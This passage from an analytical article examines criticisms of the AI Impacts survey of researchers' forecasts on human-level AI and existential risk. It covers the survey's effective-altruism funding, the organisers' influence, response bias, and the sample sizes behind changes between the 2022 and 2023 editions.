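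Van Erven's deeper complaint was that talk of existential risk distracts from more urgent harms. This is an objection to publishing the question, so better wording wouldn't resolve it. Grace's answer to critics like him is that learning whether most researchers take existential risk seriously is worth at least one survey, and that a survey on it doesn't exclude all other subjects.

### The organisers and their funders

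Critics also link the survey's questions to its funders. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers of effective altruism. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruism should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation.

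Grace told the magazine, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something." She pointed out that she had written a well-regarded piece on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the FAQ she argues that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to the donors to reintroduce it.

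Her argument rebuts the idea that the team adjusted results for money, but it is less convincing about influence in general. Money may be easy to find because the donors and the researchers already agree on what is worth asking, and people who worry about extinction will naturally write questions about it. They may do so honestly and still leave out what others consider important. Mitchell noticed, for example, that the six venues don't include the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there might have disagreed about which risks deserve the most attention.

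Grace has only informal evidence that the organisers' names made little difference to who responded. The combinations of logos she tried in 2022 all got initial response rates of 8% or 9%, but she acknowledges she was also changing other parts of the invitation. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

The organisers' views are a good reason to check their work, but they don't show that it contains errors. None of the critics in the Scientific American article identified a result that the team had changed or hidden. The team also published several results that would undermine an attempt to cause alarm, including the 68% who expected HLMI to do more good than harm and the forecast that full automation would probably not be possible before 2116.

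### Level and change

Almost all of these criticisms are about the estimates themselves, such as whether the median is really 5% or the date really 2047. A bias that affects every edition equally matters much less when comparing editions, so a criticism casts doubt on the 13-year shift only if there is reason to think the bias changed. AI Impacts kept the wording of the HLMI question the same, and the organisers' beliefs and main funder were also much the same in both years.

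The respondents' lack of forecasting skill could not have made their opinion appear to change when it hadn't. But unskilled forecasters may overreact to news, so a real change of opinion could still be a poor guide to how much closer HLMI had come.

Participation is the main exception, and the survey's own fame could have affected it. Few people had heard of the 2022 edition when it took place. By October 2023, invitees might have read the essay about the plane. Some would have been keen to answer, while others, like Dietterich, had decided that they disliked the survey. If worried researchers had been especially likely to take part, the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes should have risen, but it fell from 14% to 9%. This makes it unlikely that alarmed researchers dominated the responses, though people who expected HLMI soon and were cheerful about it could still have been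 especially likely to answer.

Swisher's point about small numbers matters more for changes between surveys than for the results of a single survey. The control version of the extinction question had 162 answers in 2022 and 661 in 2023, so the share of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% would have had to change by about 9 percentage points to stand out from chance. The HLMI forecast had 461 and 1,714 answers, which made a change of opinion about timing much easier to detect than one about extinction.
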